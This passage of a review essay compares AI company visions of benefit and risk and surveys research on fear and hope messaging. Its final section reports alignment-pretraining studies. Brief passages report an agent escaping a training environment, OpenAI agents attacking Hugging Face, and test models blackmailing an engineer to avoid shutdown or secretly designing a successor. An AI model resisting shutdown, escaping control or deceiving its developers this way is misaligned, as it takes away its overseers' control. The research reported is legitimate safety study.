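- AI serves science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

Burnham wants "elected governments serving the public" to shape AI's future. But the G20 includes China and Saudi Arabia, whose rulers do not face competitive elections, so the compact would need the consent of governments that do not meet his standard.

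The documents answer the four questions roughly as follows:

| Document | Good promised | Main danger | Condition | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 | Cures, growth, longer lives | Authoritarian states take the lead | Democracies get ahead and share the benefits | Democratic governments |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Cures, less poverty | Loss of control, misuse | Safety work keeps up with capabilities | Governments, with outside evaluators |
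| OpenAI, 2025 | Abundant intelligence and energy | Misaligned AI, concentrated power | Alignment comes before wide access | Society, by an unspecified process |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | Human empowerment | People lose control | Safeguards come before each threshold | AI companies by agreement, and society |
| Microsoft, 2025 | Better medicine, clean energy | Superintelligence nobody can contain | AI has limited autonomy | Mostly Microsoft |
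| OECD, 2024 | Ten benefits | Ten risks | None between particular benefits and risks | Each government |
| International AI Safety Report | Mostly outside its remit | Misuse, malfunctions, wider social harm | None | The governments that use it |
| Manchester Compact, 2026 | Healthcare, jobs, growth | AI that improves itself without human control | Humans can always step in | Elected governments |

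### When benefits and risks meet in one decision

Amodei compares AI regulation to the rules for cars, aeroplanes and drugs, but regulators do not weigh benefits the same way for all three. They may approve a cancer drug with terrible side effects because the untreated disease is worse, but they would not approve an unusually dangerous aeroplane even if it flew useful routes. Amodei's proposal to block models that fail a high safety standard works like the aeroplane rules. The benefits of AI can affect how strict the standard is, but a model that failed it would be blocked even if it was good at medical research.

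A decision about how fast to develop AI has to weigh the risks against the benefits that a delay would postpone. Amodei feels this personally, since his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. If AI will eventually prevent a third of the roughly 60 million deaths that occur each year, postponing this by a year would result in 20 million more deaths. A catastrophe that killed all 8 billion people would be 400 times worse, so the delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk of such a catastrophe by more than 0.25 percentage points. A 90-day delay would need to reduce the risk by about 0.06 points.

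The calculation probably exaggerates the harm of waiting, because doctors could keep using existing models in the meantime. It also leaves out future generations, and counting them would strengthen the case for caution. But slowing down might not reduce the risk if a more reckless developer used the time to catch up. Amodei's case for pacing therefore depends on both how dangerous AI is and whether governments can coordinate the slowdown.

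In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) recognises a second conflict. OpenAI wants to give users as much freedom as it reasonably can, but Altman expects that it may sometimes have to limit that freedom to make society more resilient. For instance, if a new model could help either a vaccine researcher or a terrorist, the company might restrict what the model tells people about viruses. Altman does not say how much danger would justify such a restriction.

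The Manchester Compact covers AI's benefits and risks in one agreement, but its fourth part includes both medicine and misuse without ranking them, so two governments could sign it and treat the same virus model in opposite ways. Burnham's new cabinet committee may be more important here than the compact. Its job is to pursue AI's opportunities and manage its dangers, so ministers who want AI in hospitals will have to face those who worry about cyberattacks.

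### Three manifestos and the policies they leave out

Company leaders now try to be both hopeful and worried, while many others in the debate still choose one. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares three groups' manifestos, one text per group, to study "sociotechnical imaginaries", which are shared pictures of the future that affect what governments fund and regulate. It examines what future each text describes, who wins and loses, what role technology plays, and how much people can still change.

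The nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) represents people who worry about existential risk from AI. It expects a misaligned superintelligence to disempower and wipe out humanity. It wants countries to halt or strictly limit AI development together and to build an "off switch". MIRI puts survival first because no better future is possible without it.

The investor Marc Andreessen represents the accelerationists. He expects technology and free markets to create ever more intelligence, energy and wealth, perhaps even beyond Earth. He thinks more technology can solve any material problem, including those that technology caused. He therefore sees regulation as an obstacle and dismisses many of its supporters as Luddites or communists.

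The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) is among the critics who focus on present harms such as surveillance, racial bias and exploited workers. Its researchers imagine technology that marginalised communities help to design, and they want people to be free to refuse a harmful system even when engineers know how to build it.

Each picture makes some policies seem obvious and others easy to overlook. Suppose a hospital wants an AI system to decide which patients see a doctor first. Under DAIR's approach, the hospital would check whether the system treats poor or minority patients worse, and would let those patients help decide whether to use it. Andreessen would probably let the hospital try it and trust competition to remove bad products. MIRI's manifesto offers little guidance, because the system is nowhere near superintelligent. If a company were instead about to train a model that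 might escape human control, MIRI would have the clearest answer, while a policy based only on present harms might come too late.

Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that all three groups make AI's path look more fixed than it is. In their view, worries about extinction lead to centralised control by experts, accelerationism leads to deregulation, and some critics come to think that reform is futile. They prefer pragmatic rules that do not depend on a single story about the future.

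Their comparison is helpful, but one text can't represent a whole movement, and Andreessen is one investor while the other two are organisations. The charge of fatalism also fits some of the evidence poorly. MIRI would not ask countries to halt AI if it thought nothing could stop it, and DAIR's approach depends on people's ability to say no. The study shows which policies fit each picture, but it doesn't show that the manifestos caused any government to adopt them. A pragmatic regulator still needs some view of the future to decide whether to spend next year's budget on hospital software or on preparing for superintelligence.

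### Who holds power after the cures?

Norman's complaint that AI leaders promise cures and prosperity without saying who will hold power is now only partly fair. In *Our principles*, Altman writes that either a few companies will control superintelligence or power will be decentralised and held by people. He prefers the second and wants democratic processes to settle the key decisions about AI. OpenAI's *Introducing AI Futures* adds that a good balance of power must prevent one malicious person from easily harming millions and one company from controlling the economy.

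There is still no means of achieving these goals. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), OpenAI called for people around the world to decide democratically on the limits for AI, but admitted that it did not know how to organise this. More than three years later, Altman and Brockman again want society to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. Constantin notes that they do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen to a company that didn't.

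OpenAI's main answer is to give as many people as possible access to powerful AI. That would help them start businesses, learn and criticise their governments, but it would not give them control over the AI. Even if a billion people use a model, its owner can change its behaviour overnight or keep a better version for itself.

A company can reasonably reply that these decisions are not its to make. People would rightly object if Altman published a constitution for the world, too. But companies can say how they would give up some of their own power, and Anthropic has gone further in doing so. Its evaluators can look inside the company, and Amodei's proposed law would let the government block a release. His ideas for the economy are less definite. Axios lists wage insurance, tax incentives for companies that keep their staff, and possibly a universal basic income or capital accounts for everyone.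 To turn these ideas into law, legislators would still need to decide how much people receive and who pays.

### Are the visions advertisements for a race?

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic is currently winning that race. The company was preparing to go public while telling investors that its potential market was worth $30 trillion. In his newsletter *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf adds that Amodei is very concerned about AI but "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO".

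Visions can also justify spending that would otherwise seem strange. Altman writes that OpenAI buys huge amounts of computing power, despite its relatively small revenue, because it believes in universal prosperity. An investor who accepts the vision has less reason to ask when the company will make a profit. Governments do something similar. Oldenburg and Papyshev cite a 2022 study by Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach, who found that policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany all presented AI as inevitable and disruptive. Once a government has spent money on that promise, it needs results to justify the investment.

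Amodei knew about this problem in 2024, when he wrote that he had avoided talking much about AI's benefits partly because it could look like propaganda. He defends Anthropic by arguing that safety and commercial success can support each other, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". When new employees say they joined because of one of Anthropic's safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Those companies then often take more interest in the practice. If this works, a safety promise can be good advertising and also make AI safer.

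Whether a company keeps its promise when that costs money is a better test than whether it is sincere. Altman and Brockman say that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a training environment, and that the pause really hurt its competitive position. Anthropic's six-week delay also counts in its favour. But both companies chose when to stop and when to start again, so these examples show that they will accept some losses but don't show whether they would accept very large ones.

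The Race to the Top also has a downside for everyone else. Amodei admits that it works best when Anthropic is ahead, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic therefore encourages others to race toward superintelligence as well as toward better safety. Suppose the risk of catastrophe would be 20 percent without Anthropic, and its good example reduced that to 15 percent. If its progress also deprived the world of a year of safety research that would have reduced the risk by 6 points, the total would be 21 percent, slightly higher than without Anthropic.

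Nobody knows the real figures, but Amodei says in a footnote to his essay that the Race to the Top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't in the lead. A company in second place might keep much of its good influence, then, while speeding up the field less. Amodei has not shown that the extra influence of first place is worth the extra speed.

Mowshowitz also complains that Amodei asserts both the benefits of AI and the idea that careful work can make the risks very small, without arguing for either. The second claim matters more for the decision to race, because a careful company in the lead makes the world safer only if careful engineering is enough to solve alignment.

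Stephen Downes, who writes about education and technology, is harsher about OpenAI's proposal. His short comment *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026), which has the same title as OpenAI's post, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That goes too far, because a limit that rises only when a company proves its safeguards are adequate could still hold AI back for years. But each company could now claim to follow the two principles while judging its own safeguards, and nobody could show that it had broken them.

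### Do warnings protect the companies that give them?

Amodei has often been accused of frightening politicians to get rules that only large companies can afford to follow. *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, by saanyaojha, rejects this accusation and presents him as someone close to the technology who feels obliged to describe what is coming. Readers can't determine his motives and don't need to, because what matters is who would gain from the rules. A warning can be true even if it is profitable, as when a company that sells smoke alarms warns people about fires.

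According to Lawfare, Amodei replied that the laws Anthropic supports exempt smaller companies. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act tie their requirements to annual revenue of $500 million or more. Startups say this does not free them from the extra burden. For example, a large customer might demand the same safety documents from every supplier, including those the law exempts.

The burden can also fall unevenly on the companies the laws do cover. If compliance costs $10 million a year, that is 2 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million but 0.02 percent for one that takes in $50 billion. Lawmakers could reduce larger companies' advantage by basing the number of required tests on how capable and widely used a company's models are, since a company with one advanced model needs fewer checks than one with twenty.

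Several of Amodei's proposals would hurt Anthropic more than its smaller rivals. For example, a rule that delays the use of a much stronger model mostly affects companies that have one. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei also opposes weakening companies' liability for harm, and says that following the rules should not protect a company in court. He has also become less protective of the industry on state laws. In June, Anthropic was willing to let Congress override state laws if the federal rules were at least as strict. By November, Amodei wanted federal law to be mostly a minimum that states could exceed. A company trying to avoid strict regulation would normally want federal law to limit what states can do, although large companies can cope with 50 different sets of state rules more easily than small ones.

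If Amodei's warnings are meant to capture regulators, they have not worked very well so far. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception for his proposals outside Anthropic. His warnings also undercut the idea that the industry can supervise itself. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports his warning that people should not trust big technology companies to do so.

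Karpf's more practical objection was about enforcement. In September, Amodei compared the evaluators inside Anthropic to the supervisors inside banks. Karpf answered that bank supervisors have influence because the government can impose serious penalties, and a private evaluator can't. Amodei's November proposals partly meet this objection by asking for a law. Until Congress passes one, an evaluator who finds a serious problem can report it, but Anthropic still decides whether to stop.

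## Do hopeful pictures of the future change behaviour?

Amodei wrote about AI's benefits partly to give people something to fight for, and other advocates of positive visions add that constant warnings stop people from acting. Psychologists have tested parts of both ideas, mostly in experiments on health or personal goals. Only a few experiments concern ideal societies or AI.

Researchers usually report the size of an effect in standard deviations, a measure of how much people differ from one another. If 20 percent of people would take some action anyway, an effect of 0.3 standard deviations would raise that to about 30 percent, and an effect of 0.06 to about 22 percent.

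### Fear usually persuades people a little

A fear appeal describes a danger and recommends a way to avoid it, as when a leaflet shows a diseased lung and tells smokers to quit. Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to fear*, combined experiments on 248 groups totalling 27,372 people. Each experiment compared a frightening message with a milder one or none. On average, the frightening messages moved people's attitudes, intentions and behaviour 0.29 standard deviations further in the recommended direction. The researchers found very few circumstances in which fear appeals failed and none in which they backfired.

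Fear appeals worked better, with an effect of 0.43, when they said that the recommended action works, that people are able to take it, or both. *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) separated these two claims, using 158 comparisons with 19,736 people and counting only intentions and behaviour as outcomes. Messages that said the action works had an effect of 0.35, compared with 0.18 for those that didn't. Telling people that they were able to take the action made no detectable difference. A leaflet about tetanus should therefore say that the vaccine prevents the disease, but adding that vaccination is easy gains little.

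Even when messages offered no remedy, their average effect was positive, which counts against the idea that fear alone paralyses people. But about 80 percent of the messages concerned health, and about half of the samples were made up of people aged 18 to 22. In the 11 comparisons about the environment or society, the effect was only 0.06. The two meta-analyses also share many of the same experiments, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

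AI is a harder case than tetanus because the remedy is uncertain. Someone who fears tetanus can get vaccinated this week, whereas someone who signs a petition for a treaty on superintelligence has no guarantee that governments will agree to it or that it will work.

Messages also change what people say more easily than what they do. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found larger effects on attitudes than on intentions. Only one article measured behaviour, and in that experiment a flipchart about tetanus led to the same number of vaccinations with or without the frightening material.

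Critics of fear appeals often recommend positive wording instead. *How can we better frame COVID-19 public health messages?* cites a 2007 meta-analysis by Daniel O'Keefe and Jakob Jensen of 93 studies with 21,656 participants, in which messages about the advantages of preventing disease were more persuasive than messages about the disadvantages of failing to prevent it. But the difference was tiny, equivalent to a correlation of 0.03, and seemed to come mostly from messages about dental hygiene.

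### When pleasant fantasies reduce effort

The psychologist Gabriele Oettingen has spent decades studying what happens when people imagine getting what they want. In 1991, Oettingen and Thomas Wadden reported on 25 obese women in a weight-loss programme. Those who expected to succeed lost more weight, but those with rosier fantasies about being slim lost less. An expectation is a judgment about what is likely, often based on experience, whereas a fantasy can be pleasant however unlikely it is.

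That study was small, and it could not show that the fantasies caused the difference. In four experiments published in 2011, Heather Barry Kappes and Oettingen assigned people to different kinds of daydream. Positive fantasies left people with less energy, which the researchers measured partly through blood pressure. In one experiment, students who imagined an ideal week ahead felt less energetic and got less done that week than students in a comparison group. One explanation is that people who imagine success relax as if they had already achieved it. The experiments mostly used students and short time spans, so they are weak evidence about people who work toward a vision for years.

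In a 2013 paper, Kappes, Eesha Sharma and Oettingen found that people who imagined that a distant crisis had been solved became less willing to help when asked for a lot of money, time or effort. The fantasy did not reduce their willingness when the request was small. A rosy picture of the future may therefore be less likely to hurt a campaign that asks for signatures than one that asks people to change careers.

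Oettingen's remedy is mental contrasting, in which people imagine the future they want and then the main obstacle to it. *Mind wandering via mental contrasting as a tool for behavior change* describes how Oettingen's group later added if-then plans, because old habits can still get in the way of people committed to a goal. For example, a student who wants to pass an exam imagines the relief of passing and then the phone that keeps interrupting revision. The student's plan might be "If I pick up my phone before nine, I will put it in the kitchen."

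*A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Mental Contrasting With Implementation Intentions* (Wang, Wang and Gai, 2021) combined 24 results from 21 studies of this method, with 15,907 participants. People who used it did 0.336 standard deviations better at reaching their goals. The effect was 0.465 when an experimenter guided them and 0.277 when they worked from written instructions. The true effects may be smaller, because the researchers found some sign that studies with disappointing results had gone unpublished.

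### Do these results apply to policy?

Mental contrasting is the closest experimental parallel to combining a positive vision with a threat model. In the earlier finance ministry example, broadly shared AI income is the desired future, early job losses are an obstacle and the emergency tax is an if-then plan.

The order of the steps seems to matter. In several of the Oettingen group's experiments, people who thought about the obstacle first and the desired future second did not get the same benefit. The usual explanation is that imagining the goal first makes people see the present situation as something in their way. Many campaigns use the reverse order, opening with a catastrophe and closing with hope.

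However, in experiments that Oettingen, Hyeon-ju Pak and Karoline Schnetter published in 2001, contrasting strengthened people's commitment only when they thought success was likely, and weakened it when they thought success was unlikely. This helps individuals drop a hopeless goal and pursue a better one, but it could harm a policy with poor odds and enormous stakes, such as the slowdown in AI 2040. An official who contrasted that goal with its obstacles might reasonably lose interest, even though a small increase in the odds could be worth a great deal of work.

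People also have more control over personal goals than political ones. The student can move the phone, but a voter can't make two governments trust each other. The student also chooses the goal, while citizens disagree about what AI should be for. And the student learns within weeks whether the plan is working, whereas a treaty may take decades to show results. The meta-analysis is therefore decent evidence that the method could help a person inside a ministry or a campaign follow through on their own tasks, but weak evidence that publishing a vision together with a list of dangers would change the behaviour of a whole society.

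### Imagining a better society

Paul Bain and colleagues' *Collective Futures* (2013) reports eight studies in which a total of 595 people imagined society in 2050 after a change such as successful action on climate change or the legalisation of marijuana. Participants rated how this society would differ from today's in crime, technology, people's character and other respects. Support for the change was consistently associated only with expecting people to be kinder and more moral, and not with expecting better technology or less crime.

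These results are correlations. People who already favour legal marijuana may imagine its users as kinder. But in a related experiment published in 2012, Bain and colleagues found that people who doubted that humans were changing the climate were more willing to act for the environment when the message promised a more considerate society, or economic and technological progress, than when it warned of climate risks, perhaps because they did not believe in the danger.

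Julian Fernando and colleagues ran three studies on thinking about ideal societies, reported in *Functions of Utopia* (2018). In the first, people who thought more about utopias were more inclined to criticise their own society and try to change it, but also to use the utopia as an escape. In the second, an experiment, thinking about an ideal society increased people's intentions to criticise and change the real one. The third found evidence that this benefit came from mental contrasting, in which people first imagine the ideal and then compare the present with it. This is the best direct support for pairing a vision of society with an account of what is wrong now. Its main limit is that the researchers measured people's intentions and did not track what they later did.

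Later results are mixed. *What could be?*, a study of different types of utopian vision, reports that Bird and colleagues found utopian thinking made supporters of climate justice less exhausted but did not change how much collective action they took. A vision that prevents burnout could still help a movement over several years, but this is a smaller benefit than advocates usually claim.

The kind of utopia seems to matter as well. In an abstract printed in *Project Earthrise*, the proceedings of a conference on planetary health, Fernando compared a green utopia with a science-fiction one. People who wrote about the green society thought it would be warmer and more peaceful, and became more motivated to change their own society. People who wrote about the science-fiction society showed no such effects. The green vision was more motivating partly because it gave people a stronger feeling that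 one person can make a difference. The abstract gives no sample or effect sizes, but the result fits Bain's finding about kindness.

Most AI companies' visions promise cures and abundance, so they are closer to the science-fiction utopia. If these results hold for AI, such visions leave out what seems to motivate people most, a picture of how people would treat each other. But these studies did not test actual AI visions, and a promise to cure a parent's cancer may feel much warmer than a city full of robots.

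### Hopeful and alarming messages about AI

An American survey experiment in May 2024 compared the effects of hopeful and alarming articles about AI. About 3,000 people read a short definition of AI, and some of them also read a mock news article of roughly 400 words about either its benefits or its risks. On a seven-point scale, the hopeful article raised people's expectations of AI's effects on jobs, health care and other parts of life by 0.40 points, while the alarming article lowered them by 0.80. The alarming article also raised support for federal regulation by 0.21 points, but the hopeful one had no significant effect on it.

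In this experiment, hope made people keener on AI but no keener on steering it. A "motivating" message could therefore mean different things to a company that wants customers and a campaigner who wants safety laws. Participants answered straight after reading, so the experiment can't show how long the effects lasted. It also had no group that read about benefits and risks together.

A master's dissertation at Oxford assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles about catastrophic risks from AI. One article was frightening, one stressed promising efforts to reduce the risk, and one moved from fear to hope. The frightening article most increased both the belief that AI is dangerous and support for a proposed six-month pause in AI development. It raised the share of people who chose the highest of seven risk levels from 2 to 9 percent.

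By contrast, all three articles raised support for a federal AI regulator. The hopeful article had the highest average, but the differences between the articles were not statistically significant. Its readers were more likely to think regulation would work, and they found the article more credible. This resembles the evidence on fear appeals, because even the hopeful article described a possible catastrophe and then gave people reason to believe in a remedy. Its "hope" was confidence that people could manage the danger, and it did not describe an ideal society.

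The combined article did not have the strongest effect on any main outcome. This is mildly discouraging for anyone who wants to mix hope and fear in one message, but the article put fear first, so it did not test mental contrasting. The dissertation also used only one article of each kind and tested many outcomes without firm predictions, as its author acknowledges.

Hope can also depend on whether people trust those in charge of the problem. *How scientific consensus messaging promotes public support* (2026) reports two experiments in which participants read that scientists agreed about AI. The messages increased support for AI research and willingness to raise awareness, partly by making people more hopeful. The effect through hope was larger when scientists seemed able to work together well. Researchers calculate such indirect effects by assuming that the message changed people's hope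 and that hope then changed their support, but the experiments do not prove the second step.

#### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Some critics say that warnings about extinction draw attention away from harms that AI is already causing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using experiments in which 10,800 people read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, its present harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. Participants remained more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe. However, reading headlines is a brief exposure, and the result may not hold for a parliament, which has time for only a few bills on AI each year.

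Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked 1,063 Americans which of 18 messages would make them most likely to do something such as sign a petition. Each person picked the most and least compelling of four messages, and repeated this 15 times with different sets. Messages about jobs and children did best. Messages about existential risk did worst overall, though the youngest adults ranked that theme fourth of six.

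The researchers attribute this partly to people's tendency to reject reminders of death. Their survey did not test that explanation, which is hard to reconcile with the meta-analysis by Tannenbaum and colleagues, who checked whether mentioning death mattered and found no conditions under which fear appeals backfired. A simpler explanation is that people can picture losing a job more easily than a takeover by machines. All six themes were harms, so the survey can't show whether a hopeful message would have done better. It also had no control group, so it ranks the messages without showing that any of them makes people act. Trippenbach and colleagues want to mobilise the public, which could influence the strategy they recommend.

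#### Making a distant danger concrete

Engagious (2026), a research consultancy, found that a specific incident can make catastrophic risk more believable. It ran dial tests, in which people turn a dial to show their reaction as they listen to a message. In the first round, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, in August 2026, the script instead told the story of the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, and Engagious reports a sizable persuasive effect. The comparison was not randomised, and news of the attack spread between the rounds, so listeners may have arrived more worried.

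A story about one's own life can also make a risk feel closer. *The As-If Machine* (2026) describes a personal version of worldbuilding, in which an AI system helps people write about their own future under different policies. The system supplies concrete details and the person supplies feelings. For the topics of science funding and satellite cybersecurity, co-writing made the risks feel closer than reading a short standard scenario did, by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations.

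Co-writing had a less consistent effect on policy attitudes. For satellite cybersecurity, it moved attitudes by 0.54 standard deviations compared with the standard scenario. For science funding, it moved them by only 0.16, and the difference from people who wrote about something unrelated was not statistically significant. Making a future vivid is evidently not enough to change what people want done about it. Perhaps people already had firmer opinions about science funding, while few had thought about satellite cybersecurity.

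Prior opinions may also explain why experts are hard to persuade. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), AI experts were given readings on AI safety, of which they liked an extract by the computer scientist Stuart Russell best. Afterwards they were slightly more concerned on average, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance.

### Hope and fear in the same people

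The debate over hopeful and alarming messages can make the public seem split into optimists and pessimists, and surveys add to this impression by making people choose. In the Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, US voters had to pick the one description closest to their view of AI. Thirty-six percent chose "a big threat", 35 percent "concerning", 21 percent "intriguing" and 8 percent "exciting". Anyone who found AI both exciting and threatening could report only one of those views.

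Other surveys ask about risks and benefits separately. In October 2025, the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 American adults and found mixed opinions on both. Of those surveyed, 48.6 percent considered AI very or extremely risky for society, while 34.7 percent considered it that risky for the average American. People apparently distinguish between danger to society and danger to the average person, so campaigns that mention only one may miss part of the worry.

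People with mixed expectations often want regulation. In a poll reported in The Brighter Side of News' *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI*, 65 percent of Americans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. The share was 83 percent among those who expected very negative effects and 57 percent among those who expected an equal mix of benefits and harms. A campaign for safety laws therefore doesn't have to make hopeful people pessimistic first.

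Trippenbach and colleagues found something similar in a 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries. One of the two groups they considered easiest to mobilise was the "Tech-Positive Urbanites", who like technology but are also likely to act on concerns about AI. These surveys can't show whether hope makes people act, because confident, politically active people may be more hopeful to begin with. But they suggest that a message combining benefits with dangers would match what many people already think.

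### AI systems learn from these stories too

Language models also learn from stories about AI, because they are trained to predict huge amounts of text, including novels about murderous computers and research papers about deceptive AI. Some researchers fear that a model trained on many such texts will behave like the AI they describe.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training models from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words), varying only the text about AI. One model was trained on ordinary web text, and another on web text with most discussion of AI removed. Two more were trained on ordinary text plus about 1 percent invented documents. One model's documents showed AI systems behaving well in dangerous situations, and the other's showed them behaving badly. The researchers then asked each model what an AI assistant would do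 in thousands of situations, giving it one good and one harmful answer to choose from. One question came from a passage in AI 2027 in which an AI system secretly designs its successor to serve its own goals.

| What the model read | Harmful answers, on situations like those in the invented documents | Harmful answers, on other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
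| Ordinary text plus stories of AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus stories of AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had by far the largest effect, which carried over to situations the documents did not cover. The extra bad examples had a small effect that did not carry over. Removing discussion of AI helped, but much less than adding good examples. Developers who worry about the influence of gloomy scenarios can therefore add better stories without anyone having to stop publishing warnings.

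The hopeful documents also covered danger. In many of them, the AI considered a harmful action, such as resisting shutdown, and then decided against it. The model trained on little text about AI had hardly any examples of such choices, which may be why it did worse. This loosely resembles mental contrasting, but a model changes because training adjusts its internal numbers over billions of words, and the experiments on students provide no evidence about that process.

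Companies normally train a model further to make it helpful and safe. After Tice and colleagues did this and told the models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained with good examples gave harmful answers 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the one trained on ordinary text. Surprisingly, the model trained with bad examples also did better than the ordinary one. A model that has learned to recognise bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it. But when the researchers added bad examples only late in the original training, the harm could last.

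The models were small and far less capable than those companies sell. They also only had to choose between two answers, which is much easier than behaving well during a long task with incentives to misbehave. The researchers had the resources for only one training run of each kind, so chance may explain some of the smaller differences. The good examples lowered scores on tests of general ability by 2 to 4 percentage points. They also did not prevent a known problem in which a model that learns one narrow bad habit starts to misbehave more widely.

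Anthropic has tried a similar approach on larger models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe trying to stop Claude from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas. In one, an AI system facing shutdown can save itself by blackmailing an engineer. The researchers suspected that Claude treated this as the start of a dramatic story and did what AI characters usually do in science fiction.

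They therefore trained models on stories about AI systems that behave well, together with documents about Anthropic's constitution for Claude. In one experiment, this cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories were not about blackmail. Many described difficult but ordinary conversations in which the AI set boundaries or stayed calm. Adding about 12,000 of these stories to the other documents reduced misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. In tests on a smaller model, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

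Explaining the reasons for good behaviour was especially effective. Training a model on about 10,000 examples of an AI refusing temptations much like those in the test reduced misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 percent. When the AI in the examples also explained its values, the rate fell to about 3 percent. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the AI advised people on their own ethical dilemmas, worked equally well. A story that shows only a happy ending may therefore teach a model less than one that shows why a character chose it.

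Kutasov and colleagues did not compare their hopeful stories with alarming ones, so their work can't show whether frightening fiction caused the original problem. They also don't know whether the stories have to show a psychologically healthy AI or whether any AI character who is kind would do. They tested a limited set of situations and say they can't rule out others in which Claude would cause serious harm. They also don't expect these methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its later training rewards cheating.
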